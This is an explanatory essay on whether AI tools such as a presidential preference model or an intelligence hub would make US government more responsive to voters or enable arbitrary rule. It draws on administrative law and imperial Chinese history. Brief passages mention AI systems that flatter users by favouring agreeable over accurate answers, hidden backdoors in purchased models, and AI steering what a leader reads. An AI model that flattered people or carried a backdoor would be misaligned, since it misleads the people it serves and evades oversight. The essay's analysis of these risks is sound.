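# Whether removing limits on executive attention strengthens democratic responsiveness or enables arbitrary rule

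## What is the limit on a leader's attention, and what does it limit?

Executive bandwidth is the number of matters that a head of government or minister can learn about, decide and follow up in a given time. A modern government handles far more matters than this. Its leaders are accountable for benefit awards, permits, inspections and deportations that they never hear of, because officials make nearly all of those decisions for them.

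The recent argument about this limit comes largely from the United States. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argued that the real constraint on presidents has always been practical rather than constitutional, and that artificial intelligence could remove it. Rozenshtein teaches law at the University of Minnesota and was once a junior attorney in the Justice Department, where he found the federal bureaucracy very hard to govern. A president could govern it more closely with a preference model, an AI system trained to predict what a leader would decide and used to direct or check officials. Whether that is desirable depends on what the limit on attention does now, and "attention" covers at least three different jobs.

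### Learning, deciding, following up

A leader has to know that a matter exists before deciding it. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein described how the executive branch handles most questions. Officials from several offices write a memo and settle the question at their own level if they can. If they cannot, it goes to a committee of deputy department heads, then to a committee of the department heads, and occasionally to the president. So a president hears mainly about what officials could not settle. The president may never hear about a question on which every official agrees, even if the president would have disagreed with all of them.

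Even when the information is complete, someone needs time to read the file, hear the objections and choose. Rozenshtein estimates that even the presidents most interested in policy have been able to attend to only 20 or perhaps 30 major issues, such as immigration, defence and the economy, and have left everything else to the middle ranks of the bureaucracy. He gave this round figure in a lecture, without a count to support it, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

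Someone then has to check whether the order had any effect. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that, unlike in the Army, nothing happened. Career officials can delay an instruction, misread it or quietly resist it, and Rozenshtein adds that they may not know what the president wants. The resulting gap between what elected leaders want and what officials do is usually called bureaucratic drift, and it can occur without any disloyalty. Friction, by contrast, is the delay, the cost and the need for other people's cooperation in carrying out an order. Even a loyal official who needs a budget line, a contractor and a legal opinion will take months.

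A tool can make one of these jobs easier and leave another about as hard as before. Abraham Lincoln was the first president to have the telegraph in wartime, and it let him direct battlefield commanders from Washington. He could learn what was happening and send orders faster, but the telegraph did much less to make commanders comply. As Rozenshtein remarked to Goldsmith, General George McClellan could happily ignore Lincoln's messages.

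### Authority and capacity

Legal authority is what the constitution and statutes permit an executive to do or order. A capacity limit is a practical bound on what an executive can do, whatever the law permits. The two vary separately, and there are examples of every combination. People easily confuse them because a leader who cannot get something done looks much the same from outside whether the obstacle is legal or practical.

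| | High capacity | Low capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide authority** | Northern Ireland's Secretary of State in 1974 could detain terrorism suspects without trial, and considered every case himself | The US president directs a civilian workforce of about two million and can follow a few dozen issues |
| **Narrow authority** | The US cybersecurity agency runs automated systems that block over a billion suspicious network connections a year | Britain's Home Secretary in 1990 set minimum terms for prisoners already serving life sentences, and had too many cases to consider alone |

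Both British examples come from the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), a judgment on internment, the detention of suspects without trial. The law let the Secretary of State detain someone indefinitely whenever it "appeared" to him that the person was suspected of involvement in terrorism. This gave him very wide authority over any one person's liberty, but the cases were few enough that Merlyn Rees, who took the office in March 1974, looked at all of them personally. The Home Secretary's power over life prisoners applied only to people a court had already convicted, but 274 such cases came up in 1990 and ministers had to share them out. Whether capacity is high or low therefore depends on how many decisions a power generates and how much care each one needs.

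The cybersecurity example, which Rozenshtein cites, differs from the others. Software blocks a billion connections by applying rules without anyone's attention, and it performs only a single, confined kind of act.

More legal authority would not help the president much. Trump v. Slaughter concerns whether a president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. When the US Supreme Court heard the case, Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that even a complete victory for the president would leave a managerial problem, because the power to fire an agency's head does not reveal what its employees are doing.

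### How far 3,000 hours go

An illustration gives the scale. The inputs are invented, and generous. Suppose a leader works 3,000 hours a year, which is about 58 hours a week with no holidays, and spends every hour deciding things at ten minutes each:

3,000 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 10 minutes = 18,000 decisions a year.

This leaves nothing for travel, ceremony, learning what needs a decision or checking on it afterwards.

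*Workforce Size & Composition* (2026), the monthly count by the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), lists 2,017,021 federal civilian employees in September 2026, though some figures from the Department of War (formerly Defense) are incomplete. The leader in the illustration could make one decision a year for every 112 of them. Rozenshtein puts the number of employees at nearly three million, and the total depends on who is counted. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026), which uses OPM's data, leaves out the Postal Service, the intelligence agencies, uniformed troops and contractors, among others. Including any of these groups would increase the number of people per decision.

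The government makes more decisions than it has employees. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) processed 3,111,399 claims for disability compensation in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to *VA says it processed a record 3.11 million disability compensation claims* (Keller, 2026). Our imaginary leader, doing nothing else, would need about 173 years to decide them all. Claimants appealed about 3 per cent of decisions, and those roughly 93,000 appeals alone are five times what the leader could decide in a year. The Social Security Administration counted another 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*.

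Even at one minute a decision instead of ten, a leader working 3,000 hours a year could decide only 180,000 cases, under 6 per cent of the VA's claims. Longer decisions leave time for far fewer. If each of the 274 life-sentence cases of 1990 had needed five hours of a minister's time, together they would have taken 1,370 hours, nearly half the working year. Spread over 20 to 30 major issues, 3,000 hours comes to between 100 and 150 hours an issue, which seems a believable amount of work for a large policy question. So 18,000 small decisions and Rozenshtein's few dozen large issues can both describe the same person's year.

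A leader has little reason to decide disability claims personally. Rozenshtein guessed, in conversation with Goldsmith, that 99 per cent of what the executive branch does, by volume though not by importance, consists of routine rulings on individual cases. Where the law allows it, a leader can change millions of those rulings by changing the rule behind them, which may take only one decision. The 18,000 figure therefore makes a leader's control look smaller than it is, though it fairly measures how little a leader can control case by case. That limit matters when the right answer depends on details that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. It also matters when the leader needs to know whether officials are applying a new rule or something closer to the old one, and the leader may still not know a year after signing it.

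### Law built on the limit

Courts have long known about the problem, and English courts built a doctrine on it. During the Second World War, the government requisitioned a factory belonging to a company called Carltona. Wartime regulations gave the power to requisition to the Commissioners of Works, whose First Commissioner was the Minister of Works and Planning, but an assistant secretary, a civil servant in the ministry, made the decision. The company argued that a commissioner should have made it in person, citing an old maxim that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again.

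In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) the Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Greene, the presiding judge, said that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", a passage the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Adams*. He reasoned that there had been thousands of requisitions, and that the regulations could not have required the minister to consider each one personally, because public business would stop.

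Lord Greene relied on the minister's responsibility in place of the minister's attention. *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, an online digest of the case, quotes a longer extract, in which the official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own and involves no delegation. The minister must answer to Parliament for that decision, and also for giving an important matter to someone too junior to deal with it. Parliament was to be the main check, because the courts could review only whether the act fell within the powers that the legislature had granted and whether the official had acted in good faith. They could not ask whether the decision was reasonable.

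Half a century later, Molot (1994), in *The Carltona Doctrine*, praised the case as a wonderful example of legal principle making room for the realities of the modern bureaucratic state. The minister's lack of time reduced the share of the government's power over Carltona Ltd that the minister exercised in person, but it didn't reduce the power itself, and the ministry still got the factory. People therefore can't count on a busy leader to keep government small, since the usual response to a shortage of ministerial time is to let more people act in the minister's name.

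A minister's workload helps determine the limits of the doctrine. *Adams* concerned the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams, whom the authorities interned in July 1973 on an order signed by a junior minister. He twice tried to escape, and courts convicted him both times. The UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions in 2020 because the Secretary of State at the time, William Whitelaw, had not considered the case himself, which made the detention unlawful. Lord Kerr, giving the judgment, relied first on the legislation's wording, which treated making an order and signing it as separate acts and let junior ministers do only the signing. He added that the power was momentous, and he saw no reason to think that deciding every case personally would have placed an impossible burden on the minister, since Rees had done so some months later. He contrasted this with the life-sentence cases, where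 the judges had heard evidence of a heavy workload and accepted that junior ministers could share it.

If a tool let a minister give real consideration to ten times as many cases, a court reasoning as Lord Kerr did would have one less reason to infer that Parliament meant officials to decide. But the minister would not necessarily have to exercise every power personally. The general practice remains that a member of the department may exercise a minister's powers, and Parliament can expressly provide otherwise, as it did in three places in the Immigration Act 1971. In a 1976 company case, Mr Justice Brightman went further and refused to use the harm a power could do as a test of whether a minister must exercise it personally. He accepted counsel's remark that ministers sometimes act in person out of political rather than legal necessity. Lord Kerr thought Brightman was wrong to dismiss the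 gravity of a power altogether.

American law also relies on scarcity, though more on the scarcity of an agency's resources than of a president's time. Rozenshtein points to Heckler v. Chaney and similar cases, in which the US Supreme Court treated decisions not to enforce a law as presumptively beyond judicial review because agencies must choose how to use limited resources. A government able to pursue every violation could no longer give that reason for not pursuing one.

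### What is in dispute

Responsiveness is the degree to which government decisions follow what voters want. It differs from obedience to the leader, though the two are easily confused. A department that carries out every presidential order is responsive only to the extent that those orders reflect what voters want. Leaders usually connect their orders to what voters want by claiming a mandate, meaning that an election result authorised a particular policy. A candidate who won after promising lower tariffs may claim a mandate to lower them, but it is less clear what the same election authorised on the labelling of organic food.

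Arbitrary rule is power used at its holder's will, without having to follow known rules, give reasons or answer to those affected. A leader can rule arbitrarily within the law if the law is loose enough. Internment came close to this because it depended on how things appeared to one minister, although the police had to refer each case to a commissioner within 28 days or release the person. A minister's personal attention is not arbitrary in itself and can protect people. Adams was entitled to that protection and did not get it, and a detainee might well prefer a minister who reads the file to one who has no time to read it.

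Supporters of lifting the limit argue that elected leaders could then carry out what voters chose, whereas now unelected officials largely run the government by default. Opponents argue that the limit restrains leaders where the law does not, and that without it one person could intervene in every office of the state.

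## How could AI let one leader direct far more decisions?

Two American lawyers have described how a president might use AI to direct more of the government. In Rozenshtein's design, a copy of the president's views goes down to officials who have never met the president. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, instead describes a single system in the president's own office that receives information from below. Rozenshtein offers his design mainly as a warning, while DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thinks something like his is inevitable.

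### A model of the president's preferences

Developers would first train the preference model on the public record, including speeches, executive orders, social media posts and signing statements (the comments a president issues when signing a bill). They would give recent remarks more weight because people change their minds.

Officials would then have to clear each decision with the model before putting it into effect, as Rozenshtein suggested to Goldsmith. Software could also compare every memo and meeting agenda with the president's predicted wishes. One of Rozenshtein's examples is a federal rule on wetlands permits. The president may never have thought about these permits but has probably said a good deal about energy, and the model would infer a position from that.

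Finally, someone in the White House would draw a sample of recent decisions, show them to the president and adjust the model wherever the president disagreed. Rozenshtein assumes that a chief of staff already does something like this with human subordinates.

Software could entirely replace the officials who make routine rulings on individual cases. He told Goldsmith that it would not be hard to build a model that scores every asylum application, and that a White House could adjust the scoring until almost nobody or almost everybody qualified. Unlike a rule change, the new setting would apply in every office the same day, with no officials to misread or resist it.

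The preference model mainly lifts the limit on deciding. The president personally makes no more decisions than before, but predictions of what the president would decide settle many more cases. The model also helps with following up, because an official who needs clearance can't quietly choose something else. The official could still give the model a slanted description of the case or carry out the cleared decision slowly. The design does little for learning. Apart from the sample, the president would know no more than before and might know less, because the model might settle disputes that officials now pass up when they can't agree.

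### Checking a million decisions by reading 200

This design depends heavily on the sampling step, and simple arithmetic shows how far sampling can be relied on. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the model clears 1,000,000 decisions in a year, and the president reviews 200 of them at random and disagrees with 4.

4 ÷ 200 = 2 per cent

2 per cent × 1,000,000 = 20,000 wrong decisions

"Wrong" means only that the president would have decided otherwise. The decision could be lawful and sensible, and a "right" one could be neither.

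A sample of 200 can contain unusually few or many errors by chance, so the estimate needs a range. A sample this size would contain four or more errors about one time in forty if the true error rate were only about 0.5 per cent, and four or fewer about as often if the rate were about 5 per cent. These two rates are the ends of the usual 95 per cent confidence interval, which puts the number of wrong decisions between roughly 5,000 and 50,000.

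The width of that interval depends on the 200 cases reviewed and hardly at all on the million they were drawn from, so the review would take only about 33 hours at ten minutes a case. Halving the width would require about 800 cases and 133 hours, roughly what the 3,000-hour leader of the earlier illustration could spend on one major issue. A president could use the same method on the decisions of human officials today, without AI. But one correction to the model can change every later decision, whereas two million people would each have to hear about the correction and agree to follow it.

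Random sampling is poor at finding errors that cluster. Suppose the model gets 1,000 of the million cases wrong, all of them asylum claims from one small country. A random sample of 200 cases would have about an 82 per cent chance of missing them all (0.999^200). Staff could sample that country's claims separately, but only if they already suspected a problem. Finding four errors also leaves the other 19,996 or so uncorrected, and nobody has identified the people affected.

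If the president would answer 2 per cent of cases differently from one week to the next, that inconsistency might explain all four disagreements with the model. Staff could test for this by repeating some cases without telling the president. They would also need to hide the model's answer until the president had given one, since a busy person who sees a plausible answer tends to accept it.

### One system in the president's office

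DiNapoli thinks the larger gain in power would come from sending information up to the president. The president would use a single interface, the hub, connected to separate AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). Each agent would draw on its own streams of classified and unclassified data. Developers could divide the agents by department, with one each for State, Defense and Treasury, or by function, with one for briefings, another for legal analysis and another for attacking the president's plans to find their weak points.

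He prefers several agents to one for safety. If the agents keep their data separate and the briefing agent invents a fact about an adversary, the error is less likely to spread to the others. Auditors could also more easily trace each output to the agent that produced it. But keeping data separate means that an agent with evidence against the invented fact may never receive that claim, so the hub or the president would have to detect the conflict.

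DiNapoli's example is the Cuban missile crisis. After hearing from his committee of advisers, President Kennedy could have put the same question to an AI. The CIA had badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, and DiNapoli thinks AI would surely have improved the intelligence. It might have done so by combining reports that nobody had compared, but it could not have supplied facts that no agency had collected.

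This design lifts the limit on learning. It also reduces the time each decision takes, though less than one might expect. If good briefing cut that time from ten minutes to two, a leader with 3,000 hours a year could make 90,000 decisions instead of 18,000. That is still under 3 per cent of the number of disability claims the Department of Veterans Affairs processes in a year. Better briefing cannot let a president personally decide anything close to the full volume of government business, and only a substitute for the president's judgment could handle that volume.

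The hub would help a president follow up on orders wherever its data recorded what officials did after receiving them. It would have promptly shown Lincoln that McClellan was ignoring him, but Lincoln already knew that. Such information is more useful to a president who can dismiss the officials involved. A White House could build both systems, using the hub to find matters that need attention and the preference model to pass the answers back down.

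### Doubts about whether it would work

Goldsmith pressed Rozenshtein on feasibility, starting with a military example. In September 2025, American forces struck a boat a second time during the campaign against suspected Venezuelan drug smugglers, and President Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith asked why a model trained on Trump's preferences would have served him better than the defence secretary and the commander did.

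Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. He guessed that Trump would have wanted the second strike provided it brought no bad publicity, and he thought no system, human or artificial, could be sure of predicting that. He expects AI to add least in cases as prominent as this one, where the people around the president already work hard to guess what he wants, and most in obscure offices, where nobody senior is trying to guess.

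His general reply is that the model only has to predict the president better than the present chain of human subordinates does, by enough to justify switching. He makes the same reply about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its users intend. His argument assumes that AI systems would be better aligned with the president than officials are, and he accepts that this assumption is far from trivial.

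That is the right comparison, but he gives no measurements for either side. A White House could make some by mixing 200 decisions by officials with 200 by the model and asking the president to judge them without knowing which were which. But if the president objected to ten of the officials' decisions and four of the model's, the difference could be due to chance. An average would also hide the fact that a single model would make the same mistake everywhere, while thousands of officials make different mistakes, some of which cancel out or prompt a complaint from another office.

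In May 2026, the adviser David Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to drop an executive order on government review of AI models that a White House team had spent months negotiating, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. The decision surprised the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who later urged Trump to sign a slimmed-down version, which he did. If even his chief of staff could not predict him, a model would not need to be very accurate to predict him better than his aides do. But a model trained on everything Trump had said up to that morning might well have approved the original order, because he seems to have formed his preference during the call.

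Goldsmith's worry about deliberation concerns the same gap. When departments argue over a policy, they turn up facts the president did not know, and Goldsmith asked what would happen to that process if officials could look up the answer at the start. Rozenshtein called this an empirical question and said he did not know whether the executive branch needs deliberation. He added that people have repeatedly named things only humans can do and then watched machines do them.

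This is his weakest reply. AI may well be able to deliberate, but a preference model as he describes it learns what the president has already said. To replace deliberation, it would have to predict what the president would think after hearing the strongest objection to a new proposal, and the public record contains far fewer examples of that. DiNapoli's hub, with an agent assigned to attack the president's plans, would preserve more of the debate.

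Goldsmith also pointed out that a sensible president might not want a copy of the president's own views everywhere, and might prefer models trained on a trusted defence secretary or on specialists further down. Rozenshtein agreed, and thought this would still strengthen the president compared with the present arrangement. It probably would. The president would choose whose judgment to copy, but a model trained on the secretary would spread the secretary's opinions to every defence office, including opinions the president does not share, so some bureaucratic drift would return, this time from the top of the department.

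Finally, Goldsmith questioned whether the US government is competent to build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that it could not build the all-embracing version and expected routine rulings to come first. He argued instead that even a president who was 10 per cent more powerful would matter a great deal to anyone concerned with executive power, which is a much easier claim to defend. There is evidence for Goldsmith's doubt. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, warned in March 2026 that workforce cuts had left the tax service with fewer employees able to develop and support AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026).

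### Who would hold the new control?

Both designs promise the leader more control, but other people would run them. The staff who tune a preference model decide which statements count and how much. In the wetlands example, the answer may depend on whether they treat the president's remarks about energy or about clean water as the relevant ones, and the president has no time to check that choice for each of several thousand subjects. Staff would also draw the sample of 200 cases that the president relies on to find errors. An aide who liked the model's answers on immigration could leave immigration cases out, and the president would have little chance of noticing.

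The supplier of an AI system also has influence, because it can raise prices, alter the model in an update or withdraw it. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) asks how the government could be confident that a system it buys contains no backdoor, a hidden feature that changes the system's behaviour under certain conditions. The government depends less on the supplier if it runs a published model on its own computers. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not refuse to let DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, use its openly available Llama model. But Meta had still decided how to train the model.

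In December 2025, Trump spent hours in the Oval Office questioning the chatbot Grok while Elon Musk, whose company makes it, was visiting, according to *Трамп радився з нейромережею Grok перед арештом Мадуро та назвав її геніальною*, a Ukrainian report on 24tv.ua about a *Time* article that relied on the magazine's own sources. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that they would probably celebrate, because Maduro was repressive and very unpopular. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and street celebrations followed. The report shows a president consulting a commercial product on a military decision while its seller was present, though not that the answer changed his mind.

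Control might also pass to the system that selects what the leader reads. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) draws on three episodes from imperial China to argue that this could happen without anyone seizing power or meaning to. In this account, the ruler keeps the right to decide, but the practical capacity to govern moves to whoever handles the paperwork.

At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer, and after that nobody at court would contradict him. Niu compares this with training chatbots on human ratings, which can reward agreeable answers over accurate ones. The comparison is loose, since the courtiers knew the truth and were afraid, but in both cases people learn little from a report once approval depends on agreement.

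The Tang emperors found their civil service too slow for military emergencies, so they sent urgent business through palace eunuchs. In time the eunuchs could decide which reports arrived first. If news of a famine reached the emperor after he had approved a campaign, it had no effect on his decision. The modern counterpart is retrieval software, which selects the few documents that best match a question and leaves the rest unread.

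The Ming case bears most directly on the American debate. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself, which left emperors with more paperwork than one person could read. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document for the emperor to approve in red ink. He could refuse, but working out a new answer took more effort than approving the one in front of him. Hongwu's successors therefore came to depend on the people who drafted their replies.

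Plausibly, a leader cannot check most of what such a system supplies and can approve it more quickly than check it, and these same conditions make a leader want the system. But control shifts away from the leader only if the system's selections lead to decisions that the leader would have rejected with fuller information, and only if the leader has no other way to find out. Trump heard about the executive order from Sacks as well as from Wiles and Bessent, and that kind of rivalry makes it harder for any one source to control what a president hears. A hub that replaced the rival advisers would therefore be more dangerous than the same hub used alongside them. One advantage of software over eunuchs is that it can keep a record of the documents it left out, as Niu proposes.

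Niu also reports a statistical test covering ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score for online public services rose by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the chance that a public database recorded any AI failure there in the following year fell by about ten percentage points. The evidence is thin, with only 80 observations, and the main result misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. A second method meets that threshold but covers only six countries. Where failures were recorded, their rate showed no clear relationship with the online services score.

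Niu concedes that governments with better systems may simply have fewer failures, which would produce the same pattern. More basically, the score measures how much a government offers online and the database collects failures that became public, so neither measures who shapes a leader's decisions. The case for the trap therefore rests on its logic and history, which make it reasonable to fear but give little indication of how often it happens.

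AI would not need aims of its own to let one leader direct far more decisions. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) nevertheless argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that certain advanced AI systems already function as centres of power in their own right. A more ordinary danger is that AI may hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis", as the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, published in *Time*. The leader would then still be in control and have more reach than before, but worse information about where to use it.

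Leaders may also willingly hand control to AI. DiNapoli cites research by the software company SAP in which 44 per cent of senior executives said they would let AI's analysis override a decision they had already planned, and another 38 per cent said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. This is weak evidence of what a president would do, because people don't always act as they tell a software company's researchers they would, and a president answers to more people than a chief executive does. DiNapoli still considers the possibility serious enough to ask whether the Constitution requires a president to maintain independent judgment.

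### How far adoption has gone

The federal government does not currently work like either design. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the most advanced AI systems had "yet to fundamentally transform" how the executive branch works. They were unsure whether the cause was the technology, bureaucratic inertia or something else, but they expected the change to come sooner or later.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects an inventory of AI uses from federal agencies. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, about half, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning that they can shape a decision with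 legal or other serious consequences for someone. Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the high-impact uses and the Justice Department for 114.

The total's growth rate depends on the starting figure. Government Executive gives 1,757 uses for 2024, which makes the increase 105 per cent. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, which makes it 69 per cent, although the magazine says the total more than doubled. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether the rise reflected new uses or improved reporting, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA alone reported 425 uses.

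The inventory is also incomplete. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify their use of ordinary commercial products without listing each one, unless the use is high-impact, and it exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from that certification. Deciding which uses are high-impact also takes judgment. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management. A count of uses also doesn't show how many decisions each one affects, since a transcription tool and a model that ranks benefit claims each count once.

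Reports from the autumn of 2026 describe mostly modest gains. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves its users about two hours a week. The department's media-monitoring tool also helps staff brief senior officials faster, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Look Beyond AI Pilots to Build Mission-Ready Capabilities* (2026), which is a small case of information flowing upwards. ExecutiveGov's *CBP, Commerce Apply AI to Advance IT Modernization* (2026) describes how the Census Bureau and other Commerce Department bodies have connected their data to an AI service shared across the government. Those connections resemble DiNapoli's spokes, but they serve the department's own staff rather than a hub in the Oval Office.

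Adoption of AI agents is further behind. In a survey sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, 15 per cent of federal technology executives said their agencies were using agents, and 53 per cent said they were exploring or piloting them, ExecutiveGov reports. The tax service uses agents to process customer requests, and the supplier says the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions.

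That restriction may not last everywhere. Keeping a human in the loop means requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, called this "untenable" in government because staff cuts had left too few people to approve decisions. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and constant monitoring instead. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop. Rojas was talking about computer systems and security, not asylum claims, but his reason would apply to any office whose staff has shrunk faster than its workload.

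Cost may slow this down. Many agencies had a year's access to leading models for a dollar or less and now face prices that rise with use. The GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal AI use to slow significantly over eight to ten months as the introductory deals end, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. Two McKinsey partners predict in FedScoop's *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase* that AI will become a budget item that Congress can see and question. At usage-based prices, a White House that wanted a model to clear every government decision would pay more with each decision it added, and would have to ask Congress for the money.

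## Why might greater executive capacity make government answer better to voters?

The democratic case for giving leaders a longer reach depends on a chain with four links:

1. Voters choose the leader.
2. The leader directs officials.
3. Officials do what the leader directs.
4. Voters judge the results, and reward or punish the leader at the next election.

Voters have some influence over officials they will never hear of if they hold the leader responsible for what officials do and officials follow the leader's instructions. A leader who wants to win again, or wants the party to, then has a reason to make officials do what voters will like. Voters lose this influence if officials ignore their instructions, because those officials then answer to nobody whom voters can remove. They also lose it if nobody blames the leader, who then has little reason to care what officials do.

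Limited attention weakens an elected leader's control over officials. However wide their legal authority, leaders can't direct officials on matters they never hear about. Supporters of greater capacity conclude that if a president could oversee ten times as many decisions, voters would gain influence over ten times as much of the government.

A short calculation shows what that conclusion requires. Let *s* be the share of decisions that the leader controls. Suppose those decisions match what most voters want with probability *a*, and the decisions that officials make on their own match it with probability *c*. Then:

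share of all decisions that match = s × a + (1 − s) × c

Giving a leader more reach makes government more responsive only if the leader agrees with voters more often than officials do when left alone. A leader who often disagrees with voters can still meet this condition if officials disagree with them more often. In a hypothetical case where the leader agrees with voters 70 per cent of the time and officials 60 per cent, raising the leader's share of decisions from 5 to 50 per cent would raise the share of decisions that match voters' views from 60.5 to 65 per cent. If officials instead agreed with voters 75 per cent of the time, the same change would lower that share from about 75 to 72.5 per cent.

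### One person to blame

In Federalist 70, one of the essays urging Americans to ratify the Constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued that putting several people at the head of a government "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each can blame the others and the public can't tell whom to punish. With one person in charge, he thought, public opinion restrains the leader and misconduct is easy to discover. Chief Justice John Roberts retold the early history of this argument in the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of an independent agency.

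Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, warned that if the president had a council, an able one would thwart the president, and the president would use a weak one to avoid blame. A modern bureaucracy can create both problems, because officials can frustrate a president's policy, and when something goes wrong the president can claim, often truthfully, not to have been told.

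James Madison applied the argument to lower officials in 1789, when the first Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the new departments. Madison said that if the president could dismiss them, a "chain of dependence" would connect officers of every rank to the president, and the president to the community.

The founders also knew that a president's attention was limited. George Washington wrote that one man could not perform all the great business of the state. Representative Fisher Ames told the House that if a president could personally execute all the laws, there would be no reason to create any other officers. Because the president couldn't, Ames said, he needed to choose assistants, control them and remove them when they proved unfit. For Ames, the power to dismiss partly made up for the attention a president could not give.

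### Kagan's case for presidential control

By the end of the twentieth century, the chain of accountability had to cover a far larger government. In 2001 Elena Kagan argued in *Presidential Administration* that presidents had nevertheless begun to control much of it, and that this was mostly good for democracy. Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, was then a visiting professor at Harvard Law School. She had worked on domestic policy in President Clinton's White House and had taken part in some of the events she described.

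President Reagan ordered OMB, the White House budget office, to review every major regulation from the executive departments. President Clinton kept a version of that review and also sent agency heads formal directives telling them what to work on. He then presented the resulting regulations to the public as his own. He used these methods on health care, welfare, tobacco and guns.

Kagan thought that presidential control of the bureaucracy made government more accountable, partly by making the exercise of power easier to see. Few citizens can tell who decided what inside a bureaucracy, which she called "the ultimate black box of government", but everyone knows who the president is, and the press follows the president everywhere. Presidential control also connected officials to voters through the president's election.

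She qualified that second claim, writing that an election result rarely proves that the public supports even the winner's main positions, let alone obscure points of regulation. She put more weight on what presidents want after they have won. First-term presidents want re-election, while second-term presidents want achievements, a chosen successor and a good place in history, and all of these are easier to get with public approval. She conceded that presidents sometimes favour a narrow group anyway, citing the pardons Clinton granted on his last day in office.

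Her main argument compares the president with those who would otherwise control regulation, namely appointed officials, permanent staff, interest group leaders and members of congressional committees. None of them answers to a national electorate, and she thought the committees would almost certainly not represent national interests. In terms of the calculation above, she was arguing that *a* is greater than *c*. She reasoned from incentives and did not compare decisions with opinion polls, so her argument makes the ranking plausible but leaves the size of the gap unknown. The gap may also vary by subject. A president probably follows public opinion more closely on guns than on the labelling of organic food, because few voters will ever hear about the labels.

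Kagan's argument depends on presidents directing agencies openly, a condition that matters a good deal for AI. Reagan had usually tried to hide the White House's influence over regulations, and Kagan accepted that secrecy gives a president more freedom to serve narrow interests. Clinton's directives were public and carried his name. A preference model that quietly cleared or blocked wetlands permits would be closer to Reagan's method. An applicant refused by a local office could not tell whether the president, an aide who adjusted the model or the local official was responsible. To meet Kagan's condition, a White House would have to publish what it had told the model to favour, and the president would have to defend it.

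She also admitted that by "the President" she often meant the president together with close advisers, but she replied that everyone competing with the president relies on staff too, and that the White House staff is small enough to control. Even in the Reagan years, she wrote, it was hard to find cases where the staff had departed markedly from the president's general policy. Her argument dates from a time when a small staff could intervene in only a limited number of matters, and it would not apply to aides who tuned a preference model.

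### What the Supreme Court decided

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, has five members who serve seven-year terms. The 1914 law that created it let a president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), he has dismissed dozens of officials with similar protection in his second term.

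On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, six to three. Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies in federal court. The Constitution vests that power in the president, so Congress may not stop the president from dismissing the people who exercise it. The Court overruled Humphrey's Executor, a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same agency.

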